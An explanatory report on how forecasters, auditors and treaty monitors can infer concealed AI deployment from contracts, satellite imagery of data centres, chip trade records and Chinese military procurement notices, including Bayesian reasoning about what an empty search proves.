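# Measuring AI deployment when states and firms want to hide it

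## What is hidden, who hides it and who tries to measure it

Deployment of artificial intelligence (AI) means putting an AI system to real use, whether in a public product, inside the company that built it or in a secret government programme. People who study deployment want to know which systems are in use, by whom and for what. In much of the economy, companies disclose this when they answer surveys, publish sales figures and advertise their products. Armies, intelligence agencies and many other companies would rather not disclose it, so outsiders have to infer it from proxies, which are things they can observe, such as a contract, a shipment of chips or a new power line.

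People disagree about how far such inferences can be trusted. Forecasters already use them to set odds, auditors rely partly on them to check companies, and governments may one day need them to police a treaty.

### Capability, possession and use

Much confusion comes from failing to distinguish what a system can do (capability), who has it (possession) and what the holder does with it (use), since evidence of one is not evidence of the next.

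Anyone can learn something about the capability of Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model, by trying the public version, but it took a lawsuit to learn the terms on which the American military had it. In July 2025 the Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for prototype AI tools, and the official announcements gave little detail. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, that the news site The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The purposes in them range from "warfighting" to logistics. A reader can conclude that the military was buying AI tools from these firms and roughly what it hoped to do with them, but not what any unit did with them on a given day.

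The public has had to rely on anonymous sources for accounts of how the US military used Claude in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Two of them said the military used it during the operation and not only in preparing it, according to Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026). Axios could not confirm what Claude did or whether the military had accessed it through Palantir, a defence contractor that uses Claude in its own security products. Anthropic would not comment on any specific operation and denied having discussed one with the Pentagon. If that denial is accurate, Anthropic may not have known how Claude was used either.

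The corporate example is the American grocery platform Instacart, where two of the three facts were never secret. Instacart bought a pricing-software company called Eversight in 2022 and openly advertised its AI tools, saying they could raise a store's sales by 1% to 3%. Use was harder to detect because each shopper saw only their own price. *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports a test by the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative and two partners. In September 2025, they had 437 volunteers put the same goods from the same store into their online carts at the same time and send in screenshots. In the 193 usable submissions, 74% of the items appeared at more than one price, and for those items the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest.

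According to the same study, Instacart could use age, sex and household income as factors in its price experiments. Yet when the researchers checked whether age, income, gender or race predicted the prices their volunteers saw, they found only small differences, none of them statistically meaningful. The volunteers were not a representative sample, so this is weak evidence that Instacart never priced by demographics. Still, concluding that Instacart used these factors because it could would go well beyond what the test found. Even after the experiments were exposed, it was unclear who was running them. Instacart confirmed tests with roughly ten retail partners but declined to name them, according to TechSpot's *Instacart's algorithm is quietly charging people different prices for the same groceries*.

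### Why actors hide, exaggerate or keep no record

Armed forces hide capabilities because a rival who knows about one can prepare against it. But a weapon can't deter a rival who doesn't know it exists. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long describe a trade-off in which revealing a secret capability brings political advantage but reduces its effectiveness in war. They conclude that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it can potentially be duplicated and when the adversary may be unable to counter it. If so, the military systems that outsiders see are a skewed sample that overrepresents those whose owners had the least to lose by showing them.

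China's People's Liberation Army closely guards its actual technical capabilities, notes CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. But the army's units and China's state-owned defence companies published more than 66,000 procurement records in 2020, and CSET's researchers found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment among them.

States also have reasons to reveal their capabilities. Mahnken points out in *Selective Disclosure* that a government can reveal a capability to provoke its competitors into spending on defences against something they only half understand. Companies that sell AI have a simpler motive to exaggerate, which is to please customers and investors.

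Developers of the most advanced models may keep a system in-house mainly for commercial reasons. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that once a model can do the work of engineers and researchers, selling access to it gives rivals the same tool that speeds up the developer's own research. By this argument, developers have more reason to hide a system the more capable it is, so outsiders are least likely to see the systems they most want to know about.

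Law and public anger give firms further reasons for secrecy. The findings about Instacart's price tests came out on 9 December 2025. Within two weeks, at least 12 members of Congress had written to the company or to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection regulator, and Reuters had reported that the commission was investigating. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* reports that the company ended the tests on 22 December. In January, New York's attorney general wrote to Instacart about a state law, in force since November, that requires businesses to say clearly when they use personal data to affect prices. None of this proves that Instacart had kept quiet out of fear, and its own website said that shoppers did not know they were in an experiment. But any company doing something similar now has a fair idea of what could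 happen if it is discovered.

Some secrecy protects other people. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government promptly. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, which is hard to fault. But the public now knows of a capability without knowing when it arose, and that date is needed to estimate the reporting lag, the time between an event and its becoming publicly known.

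Some AI use goes unrecorded even though nobody is hiding it. An employee drafts a report with a chatbot and mentions it to no one. A supplier adds a model to its software in a routine update, and the customer's inventory still lists the old product. Such use is probably a large share of the total, though it is hard to count. Measuring it requires different methods from those used to uncover a secret programme, which has a budget and a staff, some of whom may talk. There is no file on unrecorded use for anyone to leak, and even an honest organisation will give an incomplete answer about it.

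### Forecasters, auditors and treaty monitors

A forecaster puts probabilities on questions such as whether a given army will use AI to select targets before 2030. The aim is calibration, which means that about one in five of the events given a 20% chance should happen. Forecasters usually start from a base rate, meaning how often that kind of event has happened in comparable cases, but the count leaves out hidden cases. Forecasters can work with limited knowledge as long as their probabilities reflect it. The main danger is misplaced confidence, which can come from assuming that unreported programmes don't exist or, just as easily, from assuming that they do without evidence.

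An auditor examines one organisation and needs a complete record of it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that audits of leading AI developers should cover the whole company, including systems it runs only internally. They worry that an auditor may test one component rigorously and then mistake the result for a finding about the whole organisation. They propose four levels of assurance. Current practice reaches the lowest, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. In January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible. Even an auditor with access to a company's records and staff may therefore be unable to rule out that something important is missing. Findings also become outdated, sometimes within days, as the company changes its models.

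A treaty monitor checks whether another state is keeping an agreement, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls for monitoring that would very probably detect a violation and give warning before the violator gains a meaningful advantage.

In 1977 an advisory group proposed values to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for four quantities in nuclear inspections: how much material matters, how quickly inspectors must notice a diversion, how probable detection should be, and how probable a false alarm may be. The agency accepted the figures as provisional guidelines, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists the amount that matters as 8 kilograms for plutonium.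 A state would need 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium metal into weapon components, or 3 to 12 months if it started from low-enriched uranium. These times determine how soon a warning must come to be useful.

AI has no comparably settled threshold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists better algorithms and distributed training among the core difficulties of verification. Better algorithms let a developer do more with the same chips, and distributed training lets many small data centres work together like a single large one, so any fixed threshold would soon be out of date.

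The nuclear inspectors also learned that a state's declarations can be accurate but incomplete. After the discovery of undeclared material at undeclared sites in some countries, the IAEA set out in 1993 to improve its ability to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to computing. A monitor would have to confirm that a state is using its declared AI chips as it claims, and separately that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. Most of the difficulties described in this report arise in the search for undeclared uses.

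### What silence proves

Two numbers describe how good a source of evidence is. Its detection rate is the share of real cases it finds by a given date. Its false-positive rate is the share of non-cases it wrongly reports as cases. A satellite survey that finds 6 of 10 secret data centres within a year has a one-year detection rate of 60%. If it also flags 5 of 100 ordinary warehouses, its false-positive rate is 5%.

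With the detection rate in hand, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the value of finding nothing. Let *p* be the probability, before looking, that a hidden project exists, and let *d* be the detection rate. Assume for now that there are no false positives. If the project does not exist, the search always comes back empty. If it does exist, the search comes back empty with probability 1 − *d*. The probability that the project exists, after a search has found nothing, is therefore

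*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

Suppose the probability of a hidden deployment is 50% before a search, and the search finds nothing. If the search had a 20% chance of detecting a hidden deployment, the probability falls only to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.50), or 44%. If it had a 90% chance, the probability falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50), or 9%.

| Probability before the search | After silence, detection rate 20% | After silence, detection rate 50% | After silence, detection rate 90% |
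|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 9% |
| 90% | 88% | 82% | 47% |

An analyst who began 90% sure that a secret programme exists is still close to even odds after a very good search finds nothing, while one who began at 10% now thinks it very unlikely. They can disagree without either having made a mistake. The formula also needs a measured detection rate, and measuring one requires ground truth, a trusted record of what really happened. Such records are rare for secret programmes, and a rate measured on careless actors will be too high for careful ones.

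False positives matter most to the treaty monitor, because real violations are likely to be few. Suppose 10 of 1,000 facilities are in breach, and a monitor screens all of them with a test that catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of compliant sites. The monitor would flag 9 violators and about 50 innocent sites. About 85% of the flagged sites would be innocent, and an agreement might not survive many false accusations.

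### Five views and four questions

People hold five competing views about which evidence to trust. Some think large-scale AI is hard to hide because it needs chips, electricity and buildings, which are too bulky to conceal well. Others trust procurement records and military doctrine, because they think big organisations have to write down what they want before they can get it. A third group favours leaks and insiders, arguing that only people on the inside know what a system is really for. A fourth wants compulsory disclosure, incident reports and resident auditors, because they think outsiders will have to guess until the law obliges companies and agencies to tell them. Sceptics say many uses of AI leave no trace anyone could verify, whatever the rules are.

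They disagree on four questions. How much of the hidden total do the available sources miss? How far does concealment distort the base rates forecasters start from? How does it affect the resolution of forecasts, the official decision that a question came out yes, no or undecidable? And could a state hide a large AI project from a treaty partner that was looking for it?

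## The case for tracking chips, power and buildings

Large AI systems run on thousands of specialised chips, which need electricity, cooling and a building. A company can limit knowledge of a new model to a few hundred employees, but the substation that powers the chips is harder to hide.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, argues that large AI data centres are hard to hide. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city, and public satellite images already show the transmission lines that serve aluminium smelters and desalination plants with similar needs. Chip purchases also leave records, so on this view even a classified government programme will probably have got its chips through traceable channels at some point.

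Baker and colleagues argue that a monitor should count computing power rather than another ingredient of AI, because electricity has too many other uses and data and algorithms take up too little space. Accounting for AI chips would intrude less on other activities. Their proposals cover only large-scale work, which they define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months.

People who favour tracking physical evidence still disagree about where to look first. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, starts with buildings. Scher and Thiergart would follow chips from the factory, because they doubt that anyone could reliably find a data centre that a state had tried hard to hide. Baker and colleagues likewise treat satellite images as a supplement that a determined state could evade.

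### Finding the building

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the institute maps AI data centres. Its researchers collect leads from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, then look for the sites in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for newly cleared land, found likely buildings and matched them to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

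From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse, but the combination of cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation distinguishes it. Cooling is the most useful clue because AI chips sit so close together. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard Nvidia rack of 72 chips uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in a data centre that does other work. Removing the heat this produces usually takes equipment that extends outside the building.

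Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are coarse but frequent, so analysts can use them to date when land was cleared and a roof went up. To count the fans on a cooling unit, they need commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less. Permits can supply some of the information that images miss. Backup diesel generators pollute, so American operators normally need an air-quality permit for them, and the application may give the number of generators, their power and sometimes a blueprint. Permits also show what a company intends to build before construction starts, but plans change, and some local governments put no records online.

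The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares satellite images with official claims at two sites. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the metal frame was still only nearing completion in August. Unless Khazna meant something else by "steel structures", its announcement was premature. Khazna also changed its timetable, from opening by the third quarter of 2025 to finishing an initial phase in December 2026. Correcting an exaggeration about a site that Khazna had itself advertised is easier than uncovering a secret site.

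The other site is Colossus, the data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began to dismantle the extra ones, and a satellite image from October shows 12. This is probably the best example of someone using overhead imagery to catch a company out. However, the April photographs were taken from an aeroplane, on a flight commissioned to look at a site whose location was already public.

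The Federation of American Scientists concedes that analysts may not be able to find even a very large data centre without a lead, because the buildings can be too generic to recognise. Clouds can block the view, and each recent high-resolution image can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars. For a treaty monitor, the need for a lead is the most serious of these limits, since a state hiding a data centre won't announce where it is. A government with its own satellites could presumably do better than a researcher using Google Earth, but outsiders can't say how much better.

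Analysts also want to know whether a finished building is running. In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI examined this question at a site in Inner Mongolia. It judged that the first building was operating because coloured smears in the image suggested its cooling fans were turning. Later it noticed water vapour above the towers, and cars parked outside a second building. For a third, it relied on a local government notice that the completion papers had been filed. Nobody was hiding Horinger, where work began with an official ceremony, but the example shows that the method works outside the United States.

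Infrared images would be a more direct test. Scher and Thiergart suggest a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips and cooling run constantly. The Federation of American Scientists left this test to future research and pointed to SatVu's commercial satellite HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, which takes thermal images at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres.

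### From cooling fans to a number of chips

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat, so the size of the cooling system is a guide to the power inside. Epoch AI estimates what each cooling unit can handle from its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. The next step is to work out the IT power, meaning the power available to the computing equipment alone:

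IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. A second formula turns IT power into chips:

Number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

Here the server overhead covers the other parts of each AI server, such as memory and ordinary processors, and the IT overhead covers computing equipment outside those servers.

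Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, draws about 1.3 kilowatts including its share of the server around it, so 100,000 of them need about 130 megawatts, the figure that Scher and Thiergart use. Epoch AI adds 14% for IT overhead, which brings the IT power to about 148 megawatts. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, a whole facility typically needs about 1.3 times its IT power, so this one would need roughly 190 megawatts at the substation. An analyst who has inferred 148 megawatts of IT power from the cooling units can reverse the calculation, dividing by 1.14 and then by 1.3 kilowatts to get about 100,000 chips.

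Real estimates are less precise than this example. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that 80% of its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which here would mean a range of about 71,000 to 140,000 chips.

Researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. But they have obtained the true cooling capacity in only two cases. Elsewhere they compared their model's estimates with less direct reference values, and the estimates were between 77% and 118% of those values. They had also tuned the model on that reference data, so errors at new sites could well be larger.

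Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another causes a larger error. When Epoch AI's researchers mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The Colossus estimate ran from about 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published capacity of 300. Using several independent sources helps a good deal. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates of the power for each building fell between 139 and 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

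Computing power also depends on the type of chip, which satellite images don't show. To compare sites, researchers convert each site's chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the 148 megawatts in the example would power only about 70,000 H100-equivalents. Where nobody has disclosed which chips a site uses, Epoch AI infers them from what the owner is thought to have acquired, allowing about three months between sale and use. Secret chip purchases would make this inference unreliable even if the power estimate was perfect.

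### Small sites and scattered ones

In November 2025, Epoch AI's map covered an estimated 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that coverage had reached 44%, across 86 sites, by September 2026. The estimate for 3 December is 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%.

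What the map leaves out is not necessarily secret, because the map leans towards the United States and big sites. Epoch AI warns that the many data centres under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount. Most operators on the map weren't trying to hide, so 46% is not a detection rate for hidden sites. The same methods would presumably find less if operators were trying to hide.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the lower limit for reliable satellite detection of data centres at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. This looks optimistic given the Federation of American Scientists' warning about sites many times larger. Finding a data centre among all the other large buildings in a country is harder than recognising one in a picture. Some designs also lack the usual outward signs. Amazon's standard data centre, for example, can hold tens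 of thousands of the company's Trainium chips but has no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

Analysts can also use electricity to look for hidden computing clusters, either by searching for power lines and substations that no known factory explains or by studying how much power flows through the grid. The treaty proposal assumes that inspectors would visit any site with unusually high consumption. A visit would help, though inspectors have been deceived before. A state might also avoid the grid altogether. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a military could perhaps power a large cluster without drawing on a civilian supply.

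Their main worry is distributed training. The 100,000 H100s in the example could be split across 20 data centres, with 5,000 in each, and still train a single model. Each data centre would need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, which is too little to stand out. They cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide had more than 10 megawatts in 2023, so a state would have plenty of ordinary buildings to choose from. Splitting up the work might cost more, but a state determined to break an agreement could afford, say, an extra 30%.

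As algorithms improve, training a model takes fewer chips, which leaves even less hardware to detect. At the rate of progress that Scher and Thiergart cite, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the computing power needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail.

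By contrast, the largest projects are growing. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If both trends continue, physical tracking may remain fairly good at detecting the leading developers but get steadily worse at detecting those who repeat the leaders' work two years later.

### Following the chips

Chips are easiest to count before they leave the factory, because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think a monitor could track every new AI chip from the factory to the building where it ends up.

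Even without such a system, ownership is easier to establish than location. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to a company, but had located only 15% of them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China. The rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners, and could supply many hidden clusters.

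A chip registry would require owners to declare each chip and its location, and to update the entry at every sale. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors check random samples of chips, from manufacture to destruction, to prevent anyone from assembling a large undeclared cluster. The registry would be weakest for chips sold before it began, because someone would have to trace where they had gone.

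Chips might also report their own location. *Summary*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published Scher and Thiergart's report, describes a method in which several servers at known locations each send the chip a message and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Delaying the reply can only make a chip seem farther away, and measurements from several servers narrow down the region.

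The message-timing system depends on knowing which chip replied. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret digital key, and an attacker who extracted the key could have a machine in a permitted country answer for a chip somewhere else. MIRI notes that current chips were not built to stop a well-resourced attacker from doing this. Satellite positioning is also vulnerable, because GPS signals are easy to fake. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected the message-timing system to take two to four years to design and introduce.

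For now, investigators mostly have to work from trade and purchasing records. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research group C4ADS, traces three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably still get there.

On the first route, Chinese universities and research institutions bought the chips directly. Kondi found at least 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, in records from July 2025 to January 2026. Sellers without credentials had supplied them as part of much larger contracts. The second route runs through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. Trade data show 50 shipments on this route between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million.

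The third route concerns Megaspeed, reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. It imported $4.6 billion worth from 2022 to 2025. Kondi found a network of owners who may have ties to China. Those possible ties are a good reason to investigate, but the $4.6 billion covers everything Megaspeed imported and doesn't measure how much reached China.

The university purchases work out at about $30,000 a chip. At that price the 50 shipments would have contained roughly 450 chips, which would need around 0.6 megawatts to run. That is too little for a satellite to detect, so trade records can reveal far smaller quantities than satellite images can. But they do so only when they name the chip, and a careful buyer would order "servers" instead. Kondi counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly, and thinks the findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

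If investigators traced one rack of restricted chips to a data centre in Shanghai, they would know that such hardware had arrived there, but not how many other racks had.

A company that can't buy restricted chips can rent them over the internet from a data centre in a country that can buy them, and trade records will show no shipment to the company's own country. Customs data would show a lawful import, and a satellite would show an ordinary commercial data centre. The cloud provider may know who the customer is if it has asked for identification. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that only two would make cloud providers check their customers' identity, and only one would restrict access for countries outside the agreement.

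### Owner, tenant and purpose

The outside of a data center also reveals little about who uses it. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user, but the fans and turbines would look the same whichever company's models ran inside. AI developers often rent from larger firms on unpublished terms, so even a perfect estimate of a site's size may not identify the tenant.

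A site's capacity also doesn't show how heavily its owner uses it. Average power consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI, because of idle time and maintenance. Most chips that run finished models can also train new ones. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites could even distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. Monitors with sensors inside the building might tell training from everyday use by patterns in power use or network traffic, but a well-resourced state could try to disguise those patterns.

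Physical evidence is therefore strongest for showing who has chips, and only when they have many. It helps a forecaster judge whether a country has enough chips to train a leading model, but is much less useful for judging whether an army uses AI to select targets. Baker and colleagues note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military applications, so such a programme might never need a building large enough to attract attention.

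## The case for reading procurement records and military doctrine

Even for a small AI project, an army that wants commercial companies to write the software has to tell them what it needs, and it has to teach its officers how to fight with the result. Researchers at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown, have based three large studies on this. They collect the notices that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes for suppliers and interpret them using its doctrine, the PLA's official teaching on how to fight.

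China's army is secretive, but it publishes requests for proposals (RFPs), which invite suppliers to bid. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, think it does this to reach companies that have never worked for it. China's state-owned defence conglomerates have historically struggled to develop the technology the army wants, and the army can hardly send a classified request to firms it doesn't know. Some RFPs are surprisingly specific. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and another was for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet.

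The writer of a tender has more need to be accurate than the writer of a speech or press release, because a company that misunderstands the request will build the wrong thing. An army could plant a few false requests to confuse foreign readers, but these would also confuse its own suppliers, and faking thousands would take a lot of work. These are good reasons to believe what the tenders contain, though the army may still have left things out.

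### How researchers build a procurement study

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, describe the method in the most detail. Military-civil fusion is the Chinese government's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defence work. They started with award notices for PLA contracts from January 2023 to December 2024. Each notice lists the project title and the winner, and about three-quarters also list a price.

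The researchers searched for Chinese terms such as "neural network", "swarm" and "face recognition" to find the notices that concerned AI. They then classified each candidate twice, once by checking the project title against longer lists of terms and once by having OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini model compare the notice with a written definition of "AI-related". A person read the notice and decided only when the two results disagreed.

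This makes it practical to sift a huge archive, but no human reader will see a mistake that both tests make. The title list includes ordinary words such as "data", "server" and "experiment", and the definition covers data collection and processing as well as anything that may involve AI, so a purchase of fairly ordinary servers could pass both tests. A relevant notice that uses none of the original search terms never reaches the model.

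The model also extracted the price, the winner and the losing bidders. McFaul and his co-authors checked a subset by hand and call the results accurate, but they don't give an error rate. They then sorted the more successful suppliers into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not report state ownership. Where a subsidiary named its parent, they credited its contracts to the parent, which reduced the number of suppliers with two or more contracts from 439 to 338. Because the sorting relies on what companies disclose, a firm that hides its state links is counted as nontraditional, and the researchers expect that many of the firms in that group have such links.

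For the RFPs, Probasco and her colleagues used the same filters, had the model translate the notices into English, and read a large subset themselves, checking the translations against the Chinese text. Some meanings were still uncertain. The Chinese word for "target" can also mean "object", so a request for "target detection" in space could be meant for attacking satellites or for tracking them. Some requests for an "algorithm" may have involved only ordinary orbital mathematics. The researchers generally included doubtful cases.

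### Three studies of one army

| | 2021 study | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 records | 2,857 AI-related award notices, with 1,560 winners | More than 9,000 AI-related RFPs |
| Period | 2020 | 2023–2024 | 2023–2024 |
| Best evidence of | What the PLA was buying and from whom | Who supplies it | What it wants |
| Main stated limit | Gives only a minimum for spending | No classified contracts; some early 2023 records missing | No classified requests; nothing on whether products worked |

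In the 2021 study, CSET found that AI made up about 1.9% of the public contracts the PLA awarded between April and November 2020. (The 343 AI contracts are only 0.5% of the full sample of 66,000 records, because that sample includes other kinds of record.) The PLA seemed to be buying AI mainly to analyse intelligence, predict when equipment would need repair, wage information warfare, and help autonomous vehicles navigate and recognise targets. Most of the 273 suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010, and only 8% of the suppliers appeared on American export-control or sanctions lists.

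In the 2025 study, among the 338 suppliers with at least two contracts, nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than state-owned enterprises or research institutions did. But the state-owned enterprises' contracts were worth $242.9 million, against $100.8 million for the nontraditional vendors, and were more than four times as large on average. The PLA therefore looks more open to private industry when measured by the number of contracts than by their value, though the value totals are incomplete because over a quarter of the notices give no price.

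Probasco and her colleagues found requests covering land, sea, air, space, cyberspace and what the PLA calls the "cognitive domain" of beliefs and perceptions. Many were for finding submarines and ships, an area where the PLA wants to offset American strengths. Most of the targeting requests were for locating, identifying and tracking targets, and a few were for assessing damage after a strike. Budgets were generally small and deadlines were often only three to six months, which suggests the PLA wanted prototypes. The researchers chose not to count requests by technology or military task because many were too vague or served several purposes. Their statements about what the PLA emphasises are therefore based on experienced readers' judgement rather than counts.

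Comparing the three studies to find a trend can produce absurd results. CSET estimated in 2021 that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The prices in the 2025 study add up to $535.5 million over two years, or about $268 million a year. Read as a trend, these figures would mean that Chinese military spending on AI fell by more than 80%. They much more likely measure different things, since the earlier figure estimates total spending and the later one adds up published prices.

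The two newer studies cover the same months and use the same definition of AI, but dividing 2,857 awards by 9,000 requests, which gives about a third, doesn't show what share of requests succeed. The RFP collection includes early announcements of an intention to buy as well as formal tenders, so one project could appear more than once, and the PLA may award a contract without publishing the result.

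### From a request to a system in use

To get from an RFP to a system in use, the army has to choose a supplier, the supplier has to deliver something that works, and a unit has to adopt it. If *a* is the probability that a request leads to an award, *d* the probability that an award leads to a working product, and *u* the probability that a unit takes up a working product, then

probability that a request ends in use = *a* × *d* × *u*.

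Suppose these are 60%, 70% and 40%. Each step looks fairly likely, yet only about 17% of requests would end in use. These numbers are invented, and the CSET studies measure none of the three. Probasco and her colleagues acknowledge this and offer the RFPs as a guide to where other researchers might look for signs of adoption. Unlike an RFP, a government inventory of AI systems at least lists what an agency believes it has.

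An award notice is better evidence than a request, since it shows that someone agreed to pay a named supplier. But the title may hide the purpose. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has close ties to the Chinese military, won almost $700,000 for "the Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm". Another contract was for a control simulator for "a Certain Type of UAV" (drone). Readers can learn who is working for the military and roughly in what field, but they would have to guess which weapon or unit the work is for.

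A six-month prototype that leaves no further trace in public records may have failed, or it may have worked so well that the next contract was secret. McFaul and his co-authors note that a company that does well on a public contract can gain access to non-public ones, including contracts offered by invitation or without competition. Public records therefore probably overrepresent early experiments and underrepresent the systems that matter most.

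Outsiders can occasionally trace a product from the company that made it to its use by the military. Sichuan Tengden, a company founded in 2016, sold its TB-001 combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on intelligence and surveillance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and his co-authors describe this as one of the first known cases in which a company outside the state-owned sector supplied the PLA with a complete military system. A country can see a large drone near its airspace, but outsiders can't watch a unit run software that sorts sonar recordings. The flights also don't show how much the drone relies on AI.

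Procurement records help forecasters most with questions about what an army is trying to do. Thousands of requests for help with finding and tracking targets are strong evidence that the PLA is working on AI for targeting, but much weaker evidence that it will have used such a system in combat by a given year.

### Selective publication and vanishing records

None of the notices are classified, and Probasco and her colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems among them. That absence is unlikely to be random. Green and Long argue that states reveal the capabilities whose disclosure hurts them least. This probably applies to tenders as well, although the need for new suppliers gives buyers a reason to be open. The PLA has openly requested satellite-tracking algorithms, which suggests that this need sometimes outweighs secrecy.

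Selective publication harms comparisons over time the most. The PLA published 1,039 AI-related award notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. McFaul and his co-authors report this as a 16% increase, but by their own counts it is 20%. They left out the first four months of each year because some records from early 2023 were missing, and they warn against drawing firm conclusions from the figures. Later in the study, though, they state that the PLA significantly expanded its AI procurement over the two years.

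The army's AI awards may well have risen in 2024, but the count of published notices alone can't show it. That count equals the true number of awards multiplied by the share that the army publishes. Suppose the army published half of its AI awards in 2023. The true total for the eight months counted that year would then be 2,078. If it still published half in 2024, awards rose by 20%. If it had become more open and published 60%, the 2024 total would be about 2,082, which is almost no growth. If it had become more secretive and published 40%, the total would be about 3,120, a rise of 50%.

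| Share published in 2023 | Share published in 2024 | Implied growth in true awards |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | About 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% | 50% |

A forecaster who extrapolates from the published count assumes that the army's openness stays the same. But the Chinese state may publish more tenders to attract bidders, or fewer if it notices that foreign researchers are reading them.

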